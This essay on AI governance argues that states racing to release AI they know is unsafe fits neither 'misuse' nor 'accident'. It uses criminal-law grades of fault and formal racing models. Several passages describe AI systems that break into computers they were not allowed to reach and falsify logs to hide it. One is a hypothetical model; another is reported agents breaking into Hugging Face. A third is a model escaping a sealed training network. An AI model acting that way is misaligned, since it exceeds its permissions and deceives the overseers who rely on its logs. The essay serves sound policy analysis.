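# Reckless racing between states: between deliberate misuse and accident in AI governance

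## Misuse, accident and the case that fits neither

A state races recklessly when it pursues or encourages faster AI development with less safety work than it knows the risk calls for, because it fears falling behind a rival. Writers on AI policy usually divide AI's dangers into deliberate misuse and accidents. Reckless racing is hard to place in either group, because the state does not seek a disaster but knows that it is making one more likely.

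Suppose a government learns that the most capable AI model in its country has failed its safety tests. While doing a routine task, the model broke into computers it was not authorized to access and then falsified the logs. The engineers do not know why, and they ask for four months to find out. The intelligence service reports that a rival state's best laboratory is about six weeks behind. Officials read both reports and press the company to release the model on schedule. A month later, copies of the model shut down hospital networks in a third country, and patients die.

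Either the United States or China could be that government. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and China's latest five-year plan as calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. These quotations show that leaders on both sides talk about AI as a contest they could lose, which is the belief that drives the officials in the story. Neither quotation shows that a government has overruled a failed safety test.

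### Two categories and their remedies

Misuse is harm that someone deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account. An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Someone may still be to blame for an accident.

Loss of control, unlike misuse or accident, describes an outcome and leaves the cause open. It means an AI system is acting outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. A saboteur could cause it deliberately, an engineer by mistake, and a government by hurrying. Milder, related incidents have already happened. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in October 2026 that nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise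 and had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

The standard critique of sorting AI risks by misuse and accident comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step in the causal chain leading to a harm, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in a way its makers did not intend. The choice of remedy follows from that focus. People who see misuse try to change the motives of malicious people or cut off their access, for instance by reviewing AI research before publication, restricting plainly dangerous technology or punishing culprits to deter others. People who see an accident try to make the engineers more patient, competent or cautious, and to build systems whose workings people can inspect and which do not fail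 catastrophically in new circumstances.

Neither set of remedies would do much to restrain the government in the hypothetical. There is no malicious user to lock out, because the last human act before the harm was an authorised release. The engineers were competent and careful enough to find the fault and report it, but the government refused them the time they needed. Better tests would have added detail to a warning that officials had already decided to override.

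Classifying the case as misuse would help little, because most remedies for misuse assume that somebody wants the harm. The term could still be stretched to cover it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse broadly to include any unethical use of AI, with malicious motives as the clearest example, and releasing a model that has failed its tests is arguably unethical.

### What the last step leaves out

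Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed that analysts add a structural perspective. Structural risk comes from the incentives and competition surrounding actors, and it would persist even if one actor changed its behaviour. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off. They also borrow a much-debated example from the First World War. Europe's trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one reading the railways helped to cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise.

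AI can change the situation states face, for example by making nuclear forces easier to track, which can tempt a nervous government to strike early. An existing rivalry between states can also change how people build and release AI, and this second effect is the one that matters for racing.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the case that fits neither misuse nor accident with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that feature off. They feared that an over-sensitive braking system would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who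 was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take the risk would have remained.

When the essay was written, the main official evidence on the Uber crash was a preliminary finding from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had told investigators it disabled the emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after the essay and gives a more technical account. Uber disabled the braking system that Volvo had built into the car because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's own, and because the brakes had no way to rank commands from two sources. Uber had also programmed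 its own software to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, out of concern about false alarms. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then held back hard braking for one of those seconds.

The NTSB's evidence supports the claim that switching off Volvo's automatic braking mattered. Volvo simulated the crash with the braking on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber moved its radar to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on, so the technical conflict could be solved. The evidence for a competitive motive is weaker. It comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, and the technical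 reasons in the NTSB's report neither confirm that motive nor rule it out.

The official verdict illustrates their argument well. The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the person in the driver's seat was looking at her phone instead of the road, which was the last step. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak oversight of its operators and insufficient oversight by the state of Arizona. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but wrote that the crash "was not an accident" because it was "predictable and avoidable".

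Within a country, legislatures and courts can relieve this kind of pressure by binding every competitor to the same rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that no authority stands above competing countries. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained a speed advantage. Their concern has since become common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety for companies, and adds that governments increasingly treat AI development as economically and strategically important.

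### Why "structural" is not a third box

Calling the racing state a structural risk is not enough to classify it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Whittlestone and a colleague, argues against using the term as a separate category. It treats structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk, and accidents and misuse can both have structural causes. The post describes the Uber crash, for example, as partly an accident and partly a product of bad incentives.

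A reader replied that even this account treated the case too much as an accident. The reader argued that the engineers must have realised the change would probably make the car less safe, and that they chose looking good over safety, perhaps telling themselves they had no choice. The discussion also produced a scale borrowed from law, on which recklessness (consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk of a harm one does not seek) sits between intending a harm and negligently failing to foresee it. That scale sorts people by what they knew and wanted, which we cannot learn from either the last step or the slope.

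The avalanche comparison has another weakness when the actors are states. It works best when many people could set off the slide, so that stopping any one of them achieves little. Two states lead AI development, so restraint by either one would be a large share of the restraint possible. In the hypothetical, a four-month delay would have prevented those particular deaths, though the pressure would have remained and the rival might have released something just as faulty six weeks later. The officials are still responsible for their decision, even though the pressure on them was structural.

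Recent classifications of AI risk have not settled where reckless racing belongs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives "competitive dynamics" a separate entry. The definition covers developers or "state-like actors" that race for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems, but it does not mention what those actors know about the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition mostly as a pressure that works through other mechanisms, rather than as an event that starts a disaster by itself. It comes closer to the racing state's frame of mind, describing pressure to accept risks that the participants would prefer to avoid. It also cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can encourage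 it.

### Officials and analysts still sort in two

Seven years after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, the two-way division persists in discussions between Washington and Beijing. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, spoke to VOA about the incident channel that the two governments had agreed to set up. She divided potential AI incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. The division makes sense for that purpose, because a government whose hospital systems have just failed needs to know whether it is under attack.

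Others describe the same worry. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that governments may struggle to distinguish between technical malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack. The official Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, as War on the Rocks quotes it, also has two parts. It says that the countries would jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control".

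Under Sisson's division, the hospital deaths in the hypothetical count as unexpected behaviour, because the government did not attack anyone. They do not quite fit that category either, since the model had been released and was no longer a research project. The government could truthfully tell the third country that it had not intended the deaths. If the only choice were between accident and attack, it would not have to mention that its own engineers had warned it about this behaviour a month earlier.

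The terminology is not yet settled. Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions and taxonomies first among the four functions of the standing dialogue they propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that notification be triggered when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would allow notification without first establishing intent, but it would not settle what the two governments should conclude about each other afterwards.

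### What turns on the label

Under a misuse framing, other governments would treat the racing state as an adversary and try to detect what it is doing, deter it, deny it the means and punish it. Under an accident framing, they would treat it as a fallible operator, giving it information and help and encouraging it to report problems. Either response could go wrong here. Cutting off the state's supply of advanced chips might persuade its officials that they had even less time, while offering help with safety testing would give them knowledge they already had and had set aside.

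Inspectors would face a similar difficulty. They would find no hostile plans to indicate misuse, and the test procedures and incident logs they checked for the causes of an accident might well be in good order. To show recklessness, they would need evidence that officials had been warned before they pressed for release, and a government has good reason to keep such a warning secret.

It is also hard to assign blame with either label. The rival's progress frightened the officials, who pushed the company to release the model. In ordinary speech, calling the result an accident tends to excuse all of them, as Landsberg complained about the Uber crash, although strictly it excuses no one. But if we call it misuse, we wrongly accuse the government of wanting the deaths.

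Developers in a rival country can also gain or lose from the choice of label. After the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was treating the problem as misuse. The Straits Times, by contrast, discusses the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at an Australian government data portal, as a problem of "out-of-control AI agents". The two cases may differ, since people directed the attacks that Bessent had in mind. But if a Chinese laboratory and an American one each released a faulty model under pressure from its own government, either government might not use the same label for both releases.

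## When a state's risk-taking counts as reckless

Washington and Beijing can use the same label for each other's laboratories only if the label doesn't depend on whose laboratory it is. Criminal law has a scheme that works this way, grading a harmful act by what the person who did it knew and wanted. It has five grades, while AI policy usually has two.

The best-known definition of recklessness is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to adapt. The Code has no authority over governments, whose faults fall under international law. Its definition is useful here because it splits recklessness into parts, and one can look for evidence of each separately.

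### Five states of mind

Suppose a state-backed laboratory trains a model on hacking tasks inside a network that its engineers have tried to seal. Midway through the run, the model escapes, reaches the computers that balance a neighbouring country's electricity grid and causes a blackout that kills people. These events are the same in every row of the table, and only the state of mind of the people behind the run changes.

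| State of mind | What it means | The training run |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Causing the harm is the person's conscious aim. | Officials order the engineers to leave a gap in the seal because they want the neighbour's grid to fail. |
| Knowledge of a side effect | The person does not seek the harm but is aware that it is practically certain. | Officials only want a better hacking model. Engineers tell them it will almost certainly reach the grid, and they go ahead. |
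| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the harm. | Engineers put the chance of an escape at one in ten and ask for three weeks to rebuild the seal. Officials refuse because a rival is close. |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk and was not. | Nobody tests the seal, although similar models have escaped elsewhere and any competent laboratory would have checked. |
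| No fault | The person took proper care and had no reason to expect the harm. | The laboratory tests the seal and pays outsiders to attack it. The model escapes through a chip flaw that nobody in the field knew about. |

Investigators could not tell from server logs alone which of these had happened. "Accident" can mean recklessness, negligence or no fault at all, so a government that calls the blackout an accident tells its neighbour very little about how far it was to blame.

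Under the Code, proof of intent or knowledge also satisfies a rule that requires only recklessness. A neighbour applying such a rule to the blackout would not have to establish whether the officials wanted it, which analysts of the planned US-China incident channel expect to be difficult.

### The test for recklessness, taken apart

Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". This means the person is aware of the risk and takes it anyway, even though it is substantial and nothing justifies taking it.

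Recklessness requires actual awareness of the danger, so someone who never thought of it is at most negligent, however obvious it was. The Code does not require people to foresee the exact harm, which they can rarely do. The harm need only be of the kind they had in mind and not too remote from it. Officials who worried that the model might shut down hospitals could not excuse themselves because it shut down a power grid instead. Vaguer awareness is harder to classify. Some officials may know that frontier AI is dangerous without ever having asked how. Criminal-law theorists call this opaque recklessness, and on one view the Code would need a wider definition of recklessness to cover it.

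There is no set percentage at which a risk becomes substantial. Hawaii adopted the Code's wording, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* concedes that nobody can define precisely which risks count. Jurors must weigh the nature of the risk as well as its degree, so a small chance of an enormous harm can qualify. This standard suits AI, where the harms people fear are very large and the probabilities are mostly guesses.

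The Hawaii State Legislature quotes the Code's reporter, the scholar who led its drafting, on when a risk is justified. He gave the example of a surgeon who operates knowing that the patient will very probably die. The surgeon is not reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has no safer option. The reporter also admitted that once jurors have weighed the risk, the purpose and what the person knew, any formula for the final judgement would be circular, so they have to decide whether to condemn the conduct.

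Under the Code, the test is whether the person deviated grossly from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation. For leading AI states there is almost no such standard, because only two states are in that situation. If we measured each against the other, two equally careless governments would both pass. It seems fairer to compare a government with its own conduct elsewhere, such as the testing it requires before a company may sell a new drug.

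The requirement of disregard is easy to overlook. A government that sees a danger and works seriously to reduce it has not disregarded it, even if some danger remains. Refusing outright to give the engineers their three weeks would clearly be disregard, but granting two would be harder to judge.

### The argument over "accident" and "misuse"

AI safety researchers had a version of this dispute in early 2023. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to dividing existential risk ("x-risk", roughly the risk of human extinction) into accidents and misuse. He expected irresponsible, reckless and negligent releases to be normal for any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless regulation prevented them.

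Krueger argued that calling the resulting disaster an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom "almost certainly did". Calling it misuse implies that they intended harm and that the technology did exactly what they wanted, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are somewhat selfish, he wrote, and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. This description fits a company chasing revenue better than a government, whose officials may sincerely believe they are protecting their own population. Whether a state was reckless therefore depends more on whether the risk was justified.

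Several people who replied to Krueger thought he had misread the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody could be responsible for an accident. He gave the example of a man who drives with his eyes closed for twenty seconds on a dare and "accidentally" crashes through the front door of an IKEA. He added that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the US nuclear plant, had assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, made the same point with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and blame on Boeing. Shah thought the word "structural" instead sounded as though no person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only had to be more careful, when incentives were pushing them to be less careful.

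Byrnes wanted to keep a word for unintended disaster because he found that newcomers kept assuming any talk of AI killing everyone was about somebody who wanted that, however often he told them otherwise. Against this, a commenter named Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists were abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody deserves blame.

Part of this disagreement is about connotation, since people evidently hear the word "accident" differently, but part is about what counts as intent. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, defined the two categories by whether developers intended the bad outcome. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that they had sought it or merely that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. Elsewhere in the discussion he wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". His question concerns the gap between intent and the lower grades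 of culpability, which is where reckless racing falls.

One participant proposed the term "recklessness". Bensinger thought this would backfire because researchers who don't feel reckless at work might conclude that a warning about "recklessness risk" is meant for someone else. He also thought it would lead people to argue about psychology when they should be examining the properties of the AI system. He preferred "accident risk" because it was vaguer, though he thought its main fault was that it sounded minor.

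The legal test answers his first worry fairly well, because it depends on what people were aware of and what they then did, not on whether they felt reckless. Evidence of that can be as ordinary as a test report, a distribution list and a date. His second worry is a good reason for engineers to avoid the word "reckless" while they are trying to find out why a model misbehaves. It is a weaker reason for a foreign government to avoid the word when another state's engineers have already found the fault, because the remaining question is about the people who overruled them.

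### Sorting risks by who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks into six types by accountability, based on whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. In one type, nobody in particular is responsible, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market. In the other five, the technology has identifiable creators. Its effects may be bigger than they expected or worse than they expected, the creators may not care about the harm, or criminals or states may turn the technology into a weapon.

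Critch and Russell use the term "willful indifference" for cases where an AI's creators do not care about the harm it causes. They illustrate it with an invented company, X-corp, whose automated product testing learns to win users by making them cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the time never seems right to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors find the system too opaque to prove anything, and X-corp carries on.

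Critch and Russell's conclusion describes this type as "willfully accepted side effects of other goals". That phrase covers two levels of legal fault, that of the official who is practically certain the blackout will happen and that of the official who puts the chance at one in ten. It makes no exception for risks taken for a good reason. X-corp accepts the harm for profit, so its story doesn't raise the question of whether the risk was justified, as the surgeon's case does.

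A racing state is hard to place in Critch and Russell's scheme. The scheme covers states as users of AI weapons, but a government that rushes an unsafe model is not using it as a weapon. Willful indifference describes the state's attitude better, but Critch and Russell wrote that category about companies. The remedies they suggest are industry standards, professional codes, regulators, and AI systems that auditors can understand. Governments would have to impose most of these, and here the government is demanding speed. The race resembles the flash crash in that neither rival alone produces the pressure. But both rivals are more to blame than the trading firms, which did not know that a crash was coming, because the officials in the hospital case had a written warning.

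### What it means for a state to know something

The *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include a corporation, so under the Code an organisation can have a state of mind. Attributing one to a government is harder. In the hospital case, the same officials read both the engineers' report and the intelligence report, but in practice the knowledge would often be scattered. A company's engineers might know that the model falsified its logs, and a technical agency might know that other models have done the same, while the leader who sets the pace has seen a one-page briefing that mentions only the rival.

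A state could be treated as knowing about a danger once a warning has reached someone with the power to delay the work, or someone whose job was to pass it on to such a person. This rule is more workable than counting what any public employee knows, since nearly every government would then be aware of nearly every danger, and awareness would not distinguish a reckless state from a careful one. It is also more workable than counting only what the leader knows, since aides could then keep the state innocent by leaving warnings out of briefings. Under this rule, a danger known only to a private laboratory is not yet known to the state, though a government that never required the laboratory to report may be negligent.

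Officials may also prefer not to find out. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. An official who strongly suspects that a model failed its tests, and therefore avoids reading the results, counts as knowing that it failed. The exception protects an official who has sincerely persuaded himself that the engineers are alarmists.

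A government can also reduce its own ability to learn about risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a Vox report on the US government's cost-cutting drive of early 2025, which targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to the paper, these included most of the federal employees working on AI, some of them on safety. Nothing it cites suggests that anyone meant to silence warnings, since the cuts affected every department. But a state that loses its technical staff becomes more likely to be negligent and less likely to be provably reckless, so it would benefit from that loss under a rule based only on awareness.

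### The claim that a worse actor would win

Officials who defend speed usually argue that the risk is justified. They say that stopping would not remove the danger and would let someone worse win.

Rendall and colleagues set out, and then criticise, a strong version of the case for racing that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in June 2024. He feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make totalitarian rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it when safety work needed time. From that position, Washington could oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of enduring totalitarianism reasonable. They also note, in his favour, that when several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may determine the outcome. If the rival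 is the careless one, a careful state that stops gives up its influence and removes little of the danger.

This argument resembles a surgeon's defence that an operation may kill the patient but no safer option exists. It holds only if the rival is racing and would continue if the first state slowed down. The first state's lead must also last long enough to be worth having, and that state must use it to improve safety. Critics dispute each of these conditions.

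The evidence that China is racing is thin. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of China racing for lasting dominance. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and something to gain from the contest. If the story persuades Beijing, it could cause the race it describes.

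In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether dropping safeguards would deliver it. He reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and argues that an advantage that disappears so fast doesn't justify giving up safety rules. Those figures predate mid-2025 and measure the gap in performance, not the time needed to close it. A small lead makes winning worth less, but it also means that a short pause could lose the lead, which is what the officials in the hospital case feared.

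Abiri also doubts that safeguards slow developers much. He points to environmental standards, which he thinks helped create electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD. This evidence is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a four-month halt to one model is a different kind of burden from a standard that every manufacturer must meet.

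The surgeon comparison depends most on whether the leader would spend its lead on safety, because the whole purpose of Aschenbrenner's plan was to buy time for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would not start a preventive war, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow its government with tolerable losses.

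Rendall and colleagues (2026) draw on a 2025 paper in which two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argued against racing. It held that a race shortens the time available for making AI safe, diverts money and people from that work and encourages secrecy. This weakens the justification for racing, because racing increases the danger that the lead was supposed to outweigh. The 2026 paper adds that states have options besides racing and surrender. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share safety techniques, much as the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state with a safer option available cannot claim that racing was its only chance.

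The surgeon comparison also fails for a reason none of these writers mentions. A patient stands to gain from the operation and has normally agreed to it. The people in the third country's hospitals had not agreed to the risk, and they stood to gain little whichever rival came first.

American criminal law has a separate defence for someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater evil. *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry, reproduces the Code's version, under which a person who recklessly brought about the emergency, or recklessly judged that the act was necessary, cannot use the defence against a charge of recklessness. The Hawaii State Legislature's *§703-302 Choice of evils* also requires the threatened harm to be imminent. A state that talked its rival into racing, or that relied on its own companies' account of the rival without checking it, would have trouble meeting these conditions.

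The necessity defence is far from settled law, however. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most US states have refused to enact any form of it, and that those that have enacted it restrict it heavily. It is still useful here as a list of things to check. International law has its own plea of necessity, with different conditions.

The argument that "the rival would win" may still justify a risk in some cases. A government could make it credible by showing that its rival was close and would not slow down in return, that the rival had refused an offer of mutual restraint, and that the government had used its own lead for safety work. Without that evidence, others have to take the government's word for the most important facts.

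### The public record in Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have both acknowledged that advanced AI is dangerous. Critch and Russell record that in 2018 Xi Jinping urged a conference to make sure that AI was "safe, reliable and controllable". In 2023 President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, agreed to work together on AI safety, a week after leading scientists and executives had publicly warned of a risk of extinction from AI. The present US administration has also acknowledged technical dangers. Its AI Action Plan, as the advocacy group ARI noted, calls for major investment in making AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust. China acknowledged the danger again in its account of the September 2026 summit.

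By then the warnings were more concrete. In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published reports on the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Officials in both capitals could read the reports, so general awareness is the best-supported element for both governments. Neither government's public record shows that officials received a warning about a particular model and overrode it, as happened in the hospital case.

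Some policymakers may lack even a general awareness of the risk. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. A leader who has heard the warnings and sincerely thinks them absurd may be negligent about extinction without being reckless. Leaders would find it harder to sincerely dismiss warnings about break-ins and damage to other people's computer systems, because these have already happened.

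Whether the risk is substantial depends on the harm in question. Experts disagree about the risk of losing control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such AI might not succeed in gaining power. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who in the same year found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If the size of a harm counts as well as its probability, that degree of doubt is arguably enough to make the risk substantial. But an official who demands stronger evidence before slowing a major industry holds a view that some experts share.

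The two records differ on disregard. Abiri reports that at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by US states, but the measure did not become law. Its supporters had warned that without it the country would lose the AI race to China. In September 2026, according to press reports that Rendall and colleagues cite, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI.

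However, the administration's plan includes safety research. Rendall and colleagues also note that it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions, which a government that put winning a race above all else would be unlikely to do. So there is good evidence that Washington has resisted measures that might slow developers, but much less evidence that it has ignored the danger altogether.

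The evidence does not show that Beijing is disregarding the risks. China drafted specific rules for generative AI services in April 2023, and Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is rushing to build superintelligence, although they point to a 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about it. But rules for chatbots may do little about loss of control, and what a secretive government says in public is a poor guide to what it tells its laboratories. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that competition holds back ambitious regulation in both China and the United States.

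The US government has openly justified its policy on national security grounds. In a message that opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised the policy as seeking supremacy in the race with China. Some of the advice behind such policies came from parties with a stake in them. Abiri quotes a submission OpenAI made to the government while the plan was being prepared, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The warning could still be true, but a government that relied on it would need to have checked it.

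China's latest five-year plan also treats technology as a contest. That is a reason to want to lead, but it doesn't imply accepting less safety to do so. If Beijing defended taking risks by arguing that the United States would otherwise win, it would have to meet the same conditions as Washington. It would start with better evidence than Washington on one of them, because the American government has stated in writing that it intends to be unchallenged.

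## How competition leads states to accept known risks

Two governments can both fear an AI disaster and still run a large risk of one, because each worries about what the other will do if it holds back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem. The "teams" racing to build the first powerful AI in the model can be companies or states.

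### A race in which nobody wants the disaster

In the model, each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Each team also chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

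In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

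Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − D. Cutting to just below that level would win the race, and would be worth about s − D to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. The laggard therefore overtakes if

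s − D > s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without spelling out the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Raising its safety to 0.5 would not help the leader, because the laggard could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. The table shows how the result changes with the lead and the enmity.

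| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model makes the strong assumption that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and because nobody knows how to measure a real laboratory's lead in units of safety. The formula is more useful for showing that a leader takes more risk when its lead is small and when its rival would hate to lose.

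Racing leaves both teams worse off. If both took complete precautions, the leader would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 when they race. They cannot simply agree to be careful, because the laggard could break the agreement and win with a safety level just under 0.8, and no court could stop a state from doing this.

Each team in the model knows exactly how likely its own AI is to cause a disaster, because it chose that probability, and no team wants a disaster. Because the model assumes this knowledge, it fits the officials in the hospital case much better than a government that nobody had warned. The model also does not show whether the rivalry justifies the risk.

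The risk comes from the leader's AI, but the leader hurries because the state behind it threatens to overtake. American laboratories are ahead by most accounts, so in this model Washington would cut corners for fear of what Beijing might do. If Chinese laboratories took the lead, their roles would reverse.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race became more dangerous when teams knew more about each other's capabilities or their own. For two teams at the maximum enmity of 1, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

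A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Making capabilities public can therefore raise the risk, but it doesn't always. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when capabilities are public and 78 per cent when each team knows only its own.

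This model unrealistically assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a chance of winning that depends on how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 in performance might give a state a 55 per cent chance of winning in a race of low decisiveness, and 88 per cent in a highly decisive one. When luck mostly determines the outcome, cutting corners gains a state little, so states stay careful. They generally take more risk as the race becomes more decisive.

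Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. A state that can see its rival's progress may find that it is hopelessly behind and stop competing, or find that the race is close and cut its precautions sharply. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, openness made the race safer at low and middling decisiveness and more dangerous only when decisiveness was high. Laboratories in the United States and China publish test scores for many of their models, so their race is closer to the open case, although neither side can see what the other has not released. If both governments also believe that a few months' lead will decide the race, their situation matches the conditions under which openness increased the danger in the simulation.

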